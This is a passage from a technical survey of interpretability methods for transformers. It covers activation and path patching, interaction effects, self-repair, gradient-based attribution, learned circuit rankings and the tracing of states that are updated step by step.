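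| L4H11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | 0.451 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

L9H9 is a real example of the hypothetical component above. Patching its clean output into a corrupted run adds 2.575 logits, but corrupting it in a clean run removes only 0.294. L9H6 is a more extreme example. It copies the correct name, yet noising ranks it among the most harmful heads in the model. A researcher who kept only the 26 heads with the highest NIE would drop it.

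Denoising fails for a different group, the previous token, duplicate token and induction heads. It gives them a PIE close to zero or slightly negative, and only one of the nine is in its top 26. These heads supply information about which position to ignore. But the corrupted prompt contains neither Mary nor John, so the name movers have no "Mary" to copy, however good that information is. The same problem affects S-inhibition heads such as L8H6, which work by redirecting other heads.

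For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of PIE across prompts is larger than its mean, so the mean is a poor predictor of a head's effect on any one prompt.

### Groups of components

Removing, or ablating, a component means overwriting its output so that it no longer carries information about the prompt. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with their corrupted values, the logit difference fell by 4.75 on average. When they did this to all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. Removing all the heads reduced the logit difference less than removing only the circuit heads on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

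The effects do not add up because the effect of the other 118 heads depends on whether the circuit is present, so no single number describes it. Removing these heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has been removed. They therefore favour the correct name in the first case and the wrong name in the second.

The effects of two components can also fail to add up when the network is entirely linear. Suppose head A sends a signal to head B, and B passes it to the output, where it adds one logit. Removing A, B or both lowers the output by one logit, because the signal is lost in each case. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this pattern in all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head. In each pair, the effect of removing both heads was smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

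The opposite happens when components can stand in for each other. On the greater-than task, removing the second MLP in GPT-2 small (MLP1, counting from zero) lowered the score by 0.374, and removing the third (MLP2) lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, more than the 0.891 obtained by adding the separate effects. The effects of removing each MLP alone therefore understate how much the model relies on the two together.

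The exact effect of removing a set of components is the sum of their single effects plus an interaction term for every pair, every triple and so on up to the whole set. For a set of 26 heads, that means 325 pair terms and about 67 million interaction terms in total.

### Self-repair

The takeover by the backup heads is an example of self-repair, in which later components compensate for one that an experimenter has removed. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that removing one attention layer made another compensate even in language models trained without dropout.

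Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text. If a head contributes 0.5 directly to the correct logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have repaired 0.3. They found self-repair in the later layers of many models. The repair was usually incomplete and varied from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head raised the correct logit.

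Besides normalisation, self-repair can come from a mechanism called anti-erasure. If one component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$, removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. The negative name movers behave somewhat like this. They push down a name that the model is about to predict, and they push it down less when the name movers are removed. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), they account for 39% of the self-repair that follows the removal of the three name movers.

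Anti-erasure alone does not create an interaction in the sense of INT. The first component has an effect of $0.3x$ whether the rest of the model is clean or corrupted, so noising and denoising give the same value. This value differs from the component's *direct* contribution, which is $x$. So a large gap between a head's direct contribution and the effect of removing it does not by itself show that a backup has switched on.

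Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent repair is of this standing kind. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the answer. They then varied the signal in these neurons gradually, from its clean value ($\lambda = 1$) through a neutral midpoint (0) to the value for the opposite answer (−1). A backup that switches on would stay flat up to some point and then jump. A standing counterweight would follow a straight line,

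$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

where $E_r$ is the contribution of a later unit $r$, $\text{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't depend on the varied neurons, and $\gamma_r$ is negative if the unit works against them. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two others fairly well. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

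The evidence is good for this range of signals, but Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights already linked them to words for true and false, so the proportions may differ in other units. The response also levels off beyond the opposite answer's value. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined, compared with 30% in Rushing and Nanda's study, though the two studies measured different things.

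Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, treat backups as dormant in the intact model. They prove that a fully dormant backup can give the same result as an irrelevant component in every measurement of single components in that model. Their method therefore measures each head's effect twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. It ranked a documented backup above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the result is specific to the name movers. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

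Those scores are measured against Wang and colleagues' list of eight backups as ground truth, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results cast some doubt on that list. When they removed the name movers, the effects of L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 changed by less than 0.02 logits, although all three resemble name movers and have a negative INT. L10H2 behaved like a real backup, and its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. L11H2 went from hurting the task (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24), so it looks more like a counterweight than a backup.

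An effect near zero in the intact model is consistent with both accounts. The component could be a dormant backup, or a counterweight whose own contribution happens to cancel its opposition. Testing intermediate signal strengths, as in Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, could distinguish the two. Both processes may also occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that when researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time, the backup response grew while copy suppression fell almost to zero.

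### Patching two components at once

Patching components one at a time can miss an interaction entirely. Suppose head A feeds head B, and their outputs, $a$ and $b$, are both 0 in the clean run. B normally outputs twice what A does. One researcher thinks the score is $a + b$, and another thinks it is $a + b + a(b - 2a)$.

- Patch A to 1. B recomputes to 2, and the extra term is 1 × (2 − 2) = 0.
- Patch B to 3. A stays at 0, and the extra term is 0 × 3 = 0.
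- Patch A to 1 and B to 3. The extra term is 1 × (3 − 2) = 1.

Only the joint patch distinguishes the two hypotheses. Kadu and colleagues calculated how much single-site patching leaves undetermined when the connections are affine. With two sites, a cubic polynomial has 10 coefficients and single-site patching can fix at most 7 independent combinations of them, leaving at least 30.0% undetermined. With five sites, it can fix at most 16 of 56, leaving at least 71.4% undetermined.

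Real connections can hide fewer interactions from single-site patching. In idealised two-site cases, a normalisation step can hide only polynomial terms of degree five or more, and a softmax or a gate can hide none. Kadu and colleagues therefore also examined 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. A cubic interaction was never completely invisible to single-site patching, but it was often nearly invisible. In 171 of the runs, the interaction predicted from the connection was more than ten times as visible under joint patching as under single-site patching, measured by its mean square. In 180 runs, this advantage was larger than for 95% of random candidates. These figures describe what an experiment could detect, and don't show that the models contain such interactions.

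To look for one directly, Kadu and colleagues tested whether a name mover's effect stays the same after an S-inhibition head has changed. They call this transport. Let $u$ be a replacement output for the S-inhibition head and $v$ one for the name mover. Write $Y_{uv}$ for the score with both replacements in place, $Y_{u0}$ and $Y_{0v}$ for the score with one replacement and the other head held at its clean output, and $Y_{00}$ for the clean score. The name mover's effect after the change, minus its effect before, is

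$$T_C = (Y_{uv} - Y_{u0}) - (Y_{0v} - Y_{00})$$

This has the same form as INT, with one other head in place of the whole bypass. In the median run, the root mean square of $T_C$ over all tested states was 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect. Individual states could deviate more, with a median worst case of 17.4%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small change in all eight sentence templates. A comparison with heads with no known role in the task was inconclusive, because most of their interactions were too small to distinguish from rounding error.

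This result can be consistent with L9H9's interaction of −2.281 because the two experiments measure different things. Kadu and colleagues forced the name mover's output to a chosen value, which blocks the normal route by which S-inhibition heads redirect its attention. They also changed only one other head, whereas INT compares a clean and a corrupted state of everything around the component. Their result supports reusing a head's measured effect after this particular upstream change, but not after an arbitrary one.

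Extrapolating from single-site data could not replace running the joint patches. A cubic model fitted to that data predicted $T_C$ with a typical error of 7.45 logits, whereas guessing zero gave an error of 0.010.

### Searching for sets of components

If single scores can't be added, the best set of ten heads may not be the ten best heads. Trying every set is impossible, since GPT-2 small alone has about $10^{19}$ sets of 14 heads. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, replace the yes-or-no choice for each component with a dial $m_i$ between 0 and 1:

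$$\bar h_i = (1 - m_i)\, f_i(\bar g_i) + m_i\, h_i'$$

Here $f_i(\bar g_i)$ is what the component computes from its current input, and $h_i'$ is its value from a run on an altered prompt. At 0 the component runs normally, at 1 the patch replaces it completely, and in between it is a mixture. Because the dials move smoothly, gradient descent can adjust all of them together:

1. Set every dial to 0.5.
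2. Run the model on a batch of prompts and measure the joint effect $\ell$, such as the proportional change in a gender-bias ratio.
3. Adjust the dials to reduce $\frac{1}{1+\ell} + \lambda_1 \sum_i m_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i m_i(1 - m_i)$. The first term rewards a large effect and keeps the gradients stable, the second favours few components, and the third pushes each dial towards 0 or 1.
4. Increase $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ gradually, so that the search doesn't discard components too early.
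5. Keep the components whose dials are above 0.5, and stop when the set is small enough.

Yan and colleagues compared this with taking the components that score highest individually and with a greedy search, which adds whichever component helps most at each step. The table shows results for choosing 10% of the attention heads in GPT-2 medium on WinoGender, a set of sentences about occupations and pronouns. The times are for the whole search, which for the greedy method goes up to 40% of heads.

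| Method | Joint effect | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Top single heads | 0.191 | 2.76 |
| Greedy search | 0.208 | 357.28 |
| Soft dials | 0.203 | 1.56 |

For these heads, adding up single scores works reasonably well, and the main gain over greedy search is speed. It works much worse in Llama-3.2-1B, where the joint effect of the heads with the highest single scores fell from 0.450 to 0.366 as the set grew from 10% to 40% of the model, while the effect of the soft-dial sets rose from 0.366 to 2.449.

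The gap is largest for MLP neurons. When up to 10% of GPT-2 small's neurons were selected, those with the largest individual effects had a joint effect of 127 on a gender-bias ratio, compared with 1,320 for the soft-dial set. In GPT-2 medium, the effect reached 68 million. A ratio of probabilities can grow that large when its denominator approaches zero, so part of these sets' effect may come from damaging the model's predictions in general. The search is also not guaranteed to find the best set, and it doesn't show what each member does.

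### What each approach costs

The figures below are for one pair of prompts and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, unless stated otherwise.

| Approach | Cost |
|---|---|
| PIE or NIE for every head | 144 patched runs, plus the clean and corrupted runs |
| PIE, NIE and INT for every head | 288 patched runs, plus the same two |
| Interactions between all pairs of heads | 10,296 joint runs on top of the single ones |
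| Gong and colleagues' search for backups of the name movers | 284 runs |
| Kadu and colleagues' transport test | Two extra readouts for each tested state of two heads |
| Greedy search for 14 heads | 1,911 patched runs |
| Soft dials | Repeated forward and backward passes, in a number that doesn't depend directly on how many heads there are |

INT only doubles the number of patched runs, so it is usually practical for a study that already patches every head. It shows that a head's effect depends on the rest of the network, but not which other heads are responsible. Gong and colleagues' search takes only slightly more computation, but someone must first supply the set of heads to remove. Soft dials need tuning, and in the smallest models they are slower than single-head scoring (0.79 minutes against 0.50 in GPT-2 small on WinoGender). Computing all interactions exactly, or averaging each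 head's effect over every combination of the others, as in an exact Shapley value, would in general take $2^{144}$ runs for the 144 heads in GPT-2 small.

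## Following pathways and estimating effects cheaply

Patching a component changes the input of everything that reads from it, so the measured effect combines all the routes from that component to the output. For example, patching an induction head in the IOI circuit shows that the head matters, but not that it acts through the S-inhibition heads. To show that, a researcher has to change only what the S-inhibition heads receive from the induction head. Connections far outnumber components, so researchers often estimate the effect of each connection from gradients instead of patching every one.

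### Path patching on three components

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to trace connections in the IOI circuit. Suppose component A reads the prompt, B reads A, and C reads both A and B and produces the score:

$$A = x, \qquad B = 2A, \qquad C = A + 3B$$

The clean prompt is $x = 1$, which gives a score of 7, and the corrupted prompt is $x = 0$, which gives 0. To measure the direct connection from A to C, without the route through B:

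1. Run the clean prompt and save A = 1 and B = 2.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and save A = 0.
3. Run the clean prompt again. Replace A with 0, freeze B at its clean value of 2, and recompute C, which gives 0 + 3 × 2 = 6. Save this value.
4. Run the clean prompt once more. Let A and B compute normally, replace C with the saved 6, and recompute anything that comes after C.

The score falls from 7 to 6, so the direct connection accounts for 1 point. To measure the route through B, the experimenter recomputes B from the corrupted A but keeps C's direct input from A clean. The score falls from 7 to 1, so this route accounts for 6 points. Ordinary patching of A changes both routes and removes all 7 points.

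The two losses add up here because C simply adds its inputs, which leaves no interaction effect between the routes.

Step 4 is redundant in this example because C itself produces the score. It matters when C is in the middle of a network, because the components after C must be able to change in response. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues froze only the attention heads and recomputed the MLPs and normalisation. A "direct" connection between two heads in their circuit can therefore pass through MLPs, whereas Meng and colleagues' severed-MLP experiment blocked such routes.

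### Testing a whole set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths by giving each path its own copy of the input. In the example above, this turns the score into

$$Y(x_1, x_2) = C\big(A(x_1),\, B(A(x_2))\big) = x_1 + 6x_2$$

where $x_1$ feeds the direct path and $x_2$ the path through B. A hypothesis lists the paths that matter. To test it, the experimenter keeps the original input on those paths, puts a different input on all the others, and checks whether the output stays the same. The number of paths doubles with each layer that information can either pass through or skip, so a network with 24 such layers has about 16.8 million. In practice, researchers test groups of paths.

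Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this to check an explanation of induction, the behaviour by which a model that has read "Nathan" completes a later "N" with "athan". In the standard account, an induction head uses a previous token head's marks to find the token that followed the current one earlier in the text, and copies it. They tested this on a two-layer transformer without MLPs, using 100,000 text samples. Their measure compares the change in the model's prediction error (its loss) when only the supposedly unimportant paths get a different input with the change when every path through the two induction heads does:

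$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean absolute change in loss, unimportant paths}}{\text{mean absolute change in loss, all paths through the heads}}$$

| Paths the hypothesis treats as important | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| The standard account | 28.2% |
| Also routes through other first-layer heads that read the same token | 48.6% |
| Also matches on several recent tokens instead of one | 55.2% |
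| Also routes by which one head repeats earlier tokens whatever their context | 73.5% |

The standard account therefore describes a real part of the mechanism but leaves out most of what these heads do. The last addition came from looking at individual words, often repeated names, on which the patched model did worse than the original.

A set of paths can reproduce the behaviour and still be incomplete, as with the IOI circuit. In a separate test, GPT-2 small had to continue a number range. Paths through 8 of its 144 heads recovered 98.0% of the effect, but other heads could still be performing the same function. The score also applies only to the inputs tested.

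### What an exact sweep costs

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. Each of the 66 pairs of layers has 144 pairs of heads, so there are 9,504 connections from one head to a later one. Steps 1 and 2 each take one forward pass per pair of prompts. Step 3 takes one pass for each of the 132 heads before the last layer, since a single pass can record the recomputed value of every receiver. Step 4 takes one pass per connection. The total is 2 + 132 + 9,504 = 9,638 forward passes for one pair of prompts. Treating a receiver's query, key and value inputs separately roughly triples that.

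Patching single neurons takes even more computation. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 neurons per token. Patching each one separately on a ten-token prompt would take about 4.6 million forward passes, not counting any tests of connections.

### The gradient estimate

Attribution patching replaces these runs with a straight-line approximation. Let $a$ be an activation in the run that receives the patch, $a'$ its value in the other run, and $m(a)$ the score as a function of that activation. The exact effect of the patch is $m(a') - m(a)$. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

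$$m(a') \approx m(a) + (a' - a)^\top \nabla m(a)$$

and subtracting $m(a)$ leaves the estimate:

$$\widehat{\text{effect}} = (a' - a)^\top \nabla m(a)$$

This is the change in the activation multiplied by the gradient of the output. Two forward passes give every $a$ and $a'$, and one backward pass gives the gradient for every activation in the network, so the number of passes is the same for 144 heads as for 4.6 million neurons.

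The same idea works for connections, where it is called edge attribution patching. A component's input is the sum of earlier outputs in the residual stream, so changing what receiver $v$ gets from sender $u$ from $u$ to $u'$ changes $v$'s input by $u' - u$. The estimated effect of the connection is that change multiplied by the gradient at $v$'s input. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, credits this extension to Syed and colleagues.

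The approximation is exact if the rest of the network responds linearly. Otherwise it can miss an effect entirely, as an example from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, shows. Let $Y = \min(x, 1)$, and move $x$ from 2 to 0:

- **True change.** $Y$ goes from 1 to 0, a change of −1.
- **Gradient at the start.** The function is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient is 0 and the estimate is −2 × 0 = 0.
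- **Gradient averaged along the path.** The gradient is 0 while $x$ falls from 2 to 1, and 1 while it falls from 1 to 0. The average is 0.5, and the estimate is −2 × 0.5 = −1.

In the opposite direction, from 0 to 2, the gradient at the start is 1, so the simple estimate is 2, but the true change is 1. Attention can saturate similarly. Once a head gives nearly all its attention to one token, small changes to its scores have almost no effect, though a large change could shift its attention to another token.

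Averaging gradients along the path is the method that Sundararajan and colleagues call integrated gradients:

$$\widehat{\text{effect}}_{\text{IG}} = (a' - a)^\top \int_0^1 \nabla m\big(a + t(a' - a)\big)\,dt$$

A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, and each step needs a separate backward pass. With five evenly spaced points at $x$ = 2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, the gradients are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the estimate is −0.8.

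The formula gives the exact effect of patching an activation if only that activation moves along the path. Common implementations instead move the whole input from one prompt to the other, so all activations change together. This saves a great deal of computation, but it estimates a component's share of a joint change, which can differ from the effect of patching that component alone.

### How close the estimates come

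In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared attribution patching with exact patching in two models that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instructions, for example by changing "left" to "right", and measured how patching each layer changed the error in the predicted movement. The correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which is indistinguishable from no relationship.

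Some of the worst failures in π0.5 involved instructions that changed the direction. In four layers, the estimates were close to zero, while the exact effects were clearly negative. But leaving out these instructions raised the correlation only to 0.097, so they don't explain the overall failure. The two models differ in many ways, and the experiment can't show which difference matters.

A common compromise is to shortlist components using gradient estimates, then measure the effects of those components by patching them. This catches components whose effects were overestimated, but misses those whose effects were wrongly estimated as zero, because they never reach the shortlist. Patching a random sample of the low-scoring components too would show how often this happens.

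### Tracing circuits of single neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used gradient estimates to find circuits at a scale where exact patching is impractical. They studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", which should be followed by "are" and "is". For each of four versions of the task, they ranked components on 300 pairs and tested the resulting circuits on 40 others.

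They judged a circuit by its faithfulness and completeness. A circuit is faithful if the model still prefers the right verb after they replace everything outside the circuit with average values. It is complete if replacing only the circuit does as much damage as replacing everything.

Circuits built from neurons inside the MLPs were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from individual coordinates of the MLPs' output vectors. Each neuron has its own nonlinear function, so it is more likely to have a distinct role than an output coordinate is.

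They improved the ranking further with RelP, a method that changes how the backward pass treats nonlinear operations. It fixes the normalisation factor, the MLP gates and the attention weights at their values in the current run, so the rest of the calculation is close to linear. RelP needed one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients needed ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests.

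To find connections, they took the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and estimated how strongly each affected the later ones. If gradients can flow through the MLPs in between, the estimate covers every route from one neuron to the other. Blocking gradients at those MLPs leaves only the more direct routes, much as freezing does in path patching. Blocking worked best, reaching over 80% faithfulness with about 10% of the candidate connections.

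Arora and colleagues also traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model computes the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The trace returned 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model output capitals of other states, and scaling could change the top answer for five of the six groups. This is direct evidence that those neurons affect the answer, but they are only a small, hand-picked part of the circuit.

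### Learning the ranking

Gradient methods score each component and then assume that the highest scorers form a good set. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, instead train the ranking so that its top components work well together, whatever the size of the set. Each training step works as follows:

1. Choose at random how many components to keep, $k$.
2. Turn each component's current score $s_i$ into a weight $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k)$ between 0 and 1, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $c_k$ is a constant chosen so that the weights add up to $k$.
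3. Run the model with each component's output set to $\alpha_i$ times what it computes plus $1 - \alpha_i$ times its value from the other prompt.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent to increase the logit difference in favour of the correct answer.

Yan and colleagues also use soft dials to mix two activations, but they add penalties to reach one small set. Varying $k$ instead gives a single ranking that covers every size, with each smaller set contained in the larger ones.

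The next table compares methods on a public benchmark with 12 combinations of model and task. Each method ranks the model's components, which are attention heads, whole MLPs and the input. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked components, patches the rest and measures the fraction of the original logit difference that remains. The score is the area under the curve that plots this fraction against the share of components kept, from almost none to all. A method would score about 1 if the components it kept matched the full model at every share.

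| Method | Passes per task | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | – | about 0.25 |
| Exact single patches, denoising | 63,000–144,000 forward | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 100–1,000 backward | 0.46 |
| RelP | 100–1,000 backward | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 500–5,000 backward | 0.82 |
| Exact single patches, noising | 63,000–144,000 forward | 1.15 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1,000–10,000 backward | 1.30 |
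| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 3,000–30,000 backward | 1.29 |
| Best other learned method | 3,000 backward | 1.48 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 500 backward | 2.06 |

Ten-step integrated gradients score higher than exact patching here. This is possible because the benchmark measures how well a ranking picks sets of components, not how accurately a method estimates single patches. When components interact, the exact effect of patching each one alone is a poor guide to which set to pick. The near-random score for denoising fits this explanation, since denoising one component at a time can miss components that have an effect only when others are clean too.

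Learning accounts for most of the new method's advantage. Arora and colleagues prove that the method's first training step, with plain gradient descent, gives on average a weighted form of integrated gradients. Without learning, the method scored 1.33, about the same as ordinary integrated gradients. On the benchmark's official leaderboard, which ranks circuits of connections on hidden test data, the trained version scored 5.6 and the runner-up scored 1.95.

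Scores this far above 1 mean that the selected parts produce a *larger* logit difference than the whole model. Training rewards this, and a circuit can achieve it by, for instance, leaving out components that suppress the correct answer. Such a circuit is good at producing the behaviour but isn't a closer copy of the model. A second measure is based only on whether the circuit's output still favours the correct answer, and it gives more weight to small circuits. On this measure, the new method averaged 0.47 on the test data, and ten-step integrated gradients had the same average on the validation data.

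RelP's weak result is also a reason for caution about the neuron study's finding that RelP was the best method on this benchmark. RelP may have done poorly partly because it holds attention weights constant, so it misses components that work by redirecting attention, such as the S-inhibition heads. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, RelP scored 0.25, no better than a random order. Letting gradients flow through the attention weights raised the score to 1.41. The same change made no difference for Qwen2.5-0.5B, so holding attention weights constant can't be the whole explanation.

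### Effects inside a network and effects in the world

Some networks themselves estimate causal effects, such as a drug's effect on patients. In a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics*, Conan (2025) applied ablation and tracing to such networks. The patient data were synthetic, so Conan knew the true average treatment effect, which was 2.0 in one dataset and 0 in another.

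In the dataset with an effect of 2.0, one of ten patient characteristics was a strong confounder, a variable that influences both who receives the treatment and how they fare. If sicker patients receive a drug more often, a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients makes the drug look worse than it is. Conan's network predicted each patient's outcome and probability of treatment, and a statistical procedure combined these predictions into an estimate of the average effect, adjusted for the measured characteristics.

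A linear probe predicted the confounder with an $R^2$ of 0.95 from the network's first shared layer and 0.69 from the last. Conan then zeroed the 10% of neurons in a layer that mattered most to the probe. This shifted the estimated treatment effect considerably, while zeroing a random 10% or the least important 10% shifted it much less. The network therefore used the neurons most important to the probe to estimate the effect.

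On the dataset with no treatment effect, Conan changed one input at a time and followed which later neurons responded. Some pairs of characteristics activated many of the same neurons, while others activated mostly different ones. Here "causal tracing" means following a change through the intermediate layers, rather than measuring which restored states recover an answer.

These experiments involve two different causal effects:

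| | Effect inside the network | Effect in the world |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The activations of chosen neurons | Whether patients receive the treatment |
| What the change affects | The network's estimate | The patients' outcomes |
| How to measure it | Rerun the network with the neurons altered | Run a randomised trial, or use patient records and assume that they include the important confounders |

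Tracing can correctly identify how a network produces its estimate of a treatment effect even when that estimate is wrong. Suppose a drug improves recovery by 2 points, but doctors mostly give it to patients who would have done better anyway, and the records don't include whatever guided that choice. The network might estimate an effect of 3 points. Tracing could correctly identify the neurons that produce this estimate, but examining them would not show that the true effect is 2.

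Conan similarly warns that the pathways found by patching may not match what would happen to real patients under a different treatment. Tracing is more useful for checking whether a network uses a known confounder. If altering the neurons that encode it leaves the estimate unchanged, the network may not be adjusting for it properly.

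## Tracing a state that is updated step by step

When a network repeatedly applies the same update to its state, researchers must specify when they patch the state as well as where, because later updates can erase, preserve or amplify the change.

### How a patch grows or fades

Let $h(t)$ be the state at step $t$, $x(t)$ the input at that step and $F$ the update rule:

$$h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))$$

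Suppose a patch adds a small change $\delta(t)$ to the state and leaves all the inputs alone. One step later, the patched and unpatched runs differ by about $J(t)\,\delta(t)$, where $J(t)$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of $F$ with respect to the state. After $k$ steps they differ by

$$\delta(t+k) \approx J(t+k-1)\cdots J(t+1)\,J(t)\,\delta(t)$$

If the state is a single number, the Jacobian is a slope. Under the rule $h(t+1) = a\,h(t) + x(t)$, that slope is $a$ at every step. A patch of size 1 shrinks to 0.001 after ten steps if $a = 0.5$, stays at 1 if $a = 1$ and grows to 6.2 if $a = 1.2$.

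In a nonlinear network the slope depends on the state. The rule $h(t+1) = \tanh(2h(t))$ has two stable values, about 0.96 and −0.96. For a run that starts at 0.96, the table compares a small patch with a large one.

| Steps after the patch | No patch | Patched to 0.86 | Patched to −0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.86 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.94 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.95 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.96 | −0.85 |
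| 8 | 0.96 | 0.96 | −0.96 |

Near 0.96 the slope is about 0.17, so the effect of the small patch quickly disappears. The large patch pushes the state across zero, where the slope is 2, and the state never returns. The Jacobians of the unpatched run would predict that both effects vanish, so they are reliable only for small patches. Gradient estimates of patching effects have the same weakness.

If a patch has no effect on the final output, the state may never have mattered, or it may have mattered for a while before later updates overwrote it. Comparing the patched and unpatched runs after every step distinguishes these cases.

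### Patching patterns that separate two algorithms

The layers of an ordinary transformer can also serve as time steps. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to follow a series of up to 100 instructions, each rearranging three or five objects. After every instruction, the model had to give the objects' current order.

A sequential algorithm would apply one instruction per layer, so it would need far more layers than these models have. An associative algorithm uses the fact that grouping doesn't affect the result, so $a_1a_2a_3a_4 = (a_1a_2)(a_3a_4)$. Each layer joins neighbouring blocks of instructions, doubling their length, so seven layers are enough for 100 instructions.

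The researchers used prefix patching to tell such algorithms apart. They changed the first instruction to make a corrupted run. Then, at one layer, they restored the clean states at every position from the start of the sequence up to a cut-off, and checked whether the model returned to its original answer.

Suppose a model uses an associative algorithm to combine four instructions, and the experimenter changes the first one. Before the first layer, the change affects only position 1, so restoring that position is enough. After one layer, position 2 holds $a_1a_2$, so the experimenter has to restore two positions. After two layers, position 4 holds the whole product, and the experimenter has to restore all four. The required prefix doubles in length with each layer. Under a sequential algorithm it would grow by one position per layer, and under a fully parallel one it would jump to the whole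 sequence after a fixed number of layers.

The trained models fell into two groups, sometimes even when runs differed only in the order of the training data. In one group, the required prefix grew exponentially, as expected from the associative algorithm. In the other, the map had an extra middle region where restoring part of the sequence recovered some information about the final order but not its parity, which is whether an even or odd number of swaps produces it. These models seem to compute parity in their early layers and the rest associatively. Probe results matched this division, and only the parity models had attention heads that picked out instructions with odd parity. There was no evidence of the sequential or fully parallel algorithm.

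The purely associative models generally performed better on long sequences. Pretrained Pythia models usually learned the associative algorithm, but training them first to predict parity alone led them to learn the parity version instead.

Li, Guo and Andreas point out that a matching pattern is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model uses an algorithm. The traces are therefore more useful for ruling out the alternatives than for proving that a model computes exactly what the idealised algorithm does.

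### Swapping states between passes of a looped transformer

A looped transformer sends its states through the same block of layers several times, so it can do more computation on longer problems without more weights. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) studies two small designs, each with a block of three layers. The main task was to follow a chain of relations through an artificial knowledge graph. Each relation maps the current entity to the next, $e_k = r_k(e_{k-1})$, and training covered chains of up to 11 relations. Training used only the final answers as targets, but the researchers knew every intermediate entity, so they could predict what a swap should do.

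One design adds the original input back in before every pass. It keeps the current entity at a fixed position, which later gives the answer, and applies one more relation on each pass. To use familiar names, suppose one run has reached Paris and is about to apply "country", while another has reached Tokyo. If the experimenter copies the state at the answer position from the Tokyo run into the Paris run, the Paris run should produce Japan next.

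The predicted entity appeared in 100% of cases at the fifth relation, 93.8% at the eleventh and 95.2% at the fourteenth, which is beyond the training range. In these cases, the model never gave the entity it would have reached without the swap.

Liang and colleagues also swapped states across time within a single run. They gave the token of the relation that the model was about to apply its own state from a pass or more later, after the model had applied it. The model then skipped that relation and applied the next one, in all 58 test cases within the training range and in 93.1% beyond it. When they gave the previous relation's token its earlier state, the model applied that relation again. The state of a relation token therefore encodes whether the model has already applied the relation.

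Adding a single vector, the average difference between unused and used states, could reset this record. At the fourteenth relation, substituting the used state cut accuracy to 9.4%. Adding the vector restored it to 93.8%, while adding a random vector of the same length had no effect.

The other design reads the input only once and passes the entity along the chain from position to position. In 14-relation chains, the researchers replaced the state at position 5 with one from a run that started from a different entity. The next entity changed as predicted in 90.6% of cases, and the fourteenth, nine relations after the replaced state, did so in 71.9%.

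Timing also affected whether a state could be used. After a few more passes, the model's output layer could still read an early entity from its state with 96.9% accuracy, but the score for the correct next entity had fallen from 0.650 to 0.038. A probe would have found the right entity in both the fresh and the aged state, though only the fresh one could support the next step. Adding a vector that separates fresh states from aged ones raised the score to 0.698.

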